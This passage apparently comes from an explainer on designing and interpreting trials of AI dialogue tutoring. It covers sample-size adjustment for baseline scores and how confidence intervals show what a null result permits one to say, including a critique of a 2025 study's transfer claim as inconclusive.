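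Adjusting for scores on the first test can reduce the number of participants needed, because those scores explain some of the variation in later scores. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.6, this reduces the number by 0.6², or 36%, to about 103 per group. If a fifth of participants don't return after a week, the team has to recruit 129 per group.

### What a null result permits one to say

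Suppose the trial has 161 people per group at the delayed test, does not adjust for the first test, and finds no significant difference. The meaning of this result depends on the confidence interval, which here extends about 3.5 points either side of the observed difference.

| Dialogue group's lead | 95% confidence interval | A true benefit of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −2.5 to 4.5 | Unlikely |
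| 3 points | −0.5 to 6.5 | Still possible |

Neither result is significant, but only the first is good evidence against a benefit of the size the team cares about. With the second, the team should report that the trial was inconclusive.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) measured transfer in UK classrooms by whether pupils correctly answered the first question of the next unit. Pupils helped by an AI tutor supervised by human tutors did so 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils helped by a human tutor alone. The paper concludes that the AI support led to more transferable understanding. A rough calculation from its published intervals puts the difference between 1.5 points in favour of the human tutors and 12.5 points in favour of the AI support, so the result is promising but inconclusive.

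A null result also applies only to what the trial compared, and might not hold for a different model, a worse text or an outcome the team didn't measure. If both groups improved equally, the dialogue may have taught people a great deal, but no more than a good text did. Some people may also have gained from the dialogue while others lost. After the first result in the table, the team could write: "A week later, people who had used the assistant scored between 2.5 points lower and 4.5 points higher than people who had read the text." If the conversation took 15 minutes and the text six, readers can then judge whether a gain of at most about 4.5 points would be worth the extra nine minutes.
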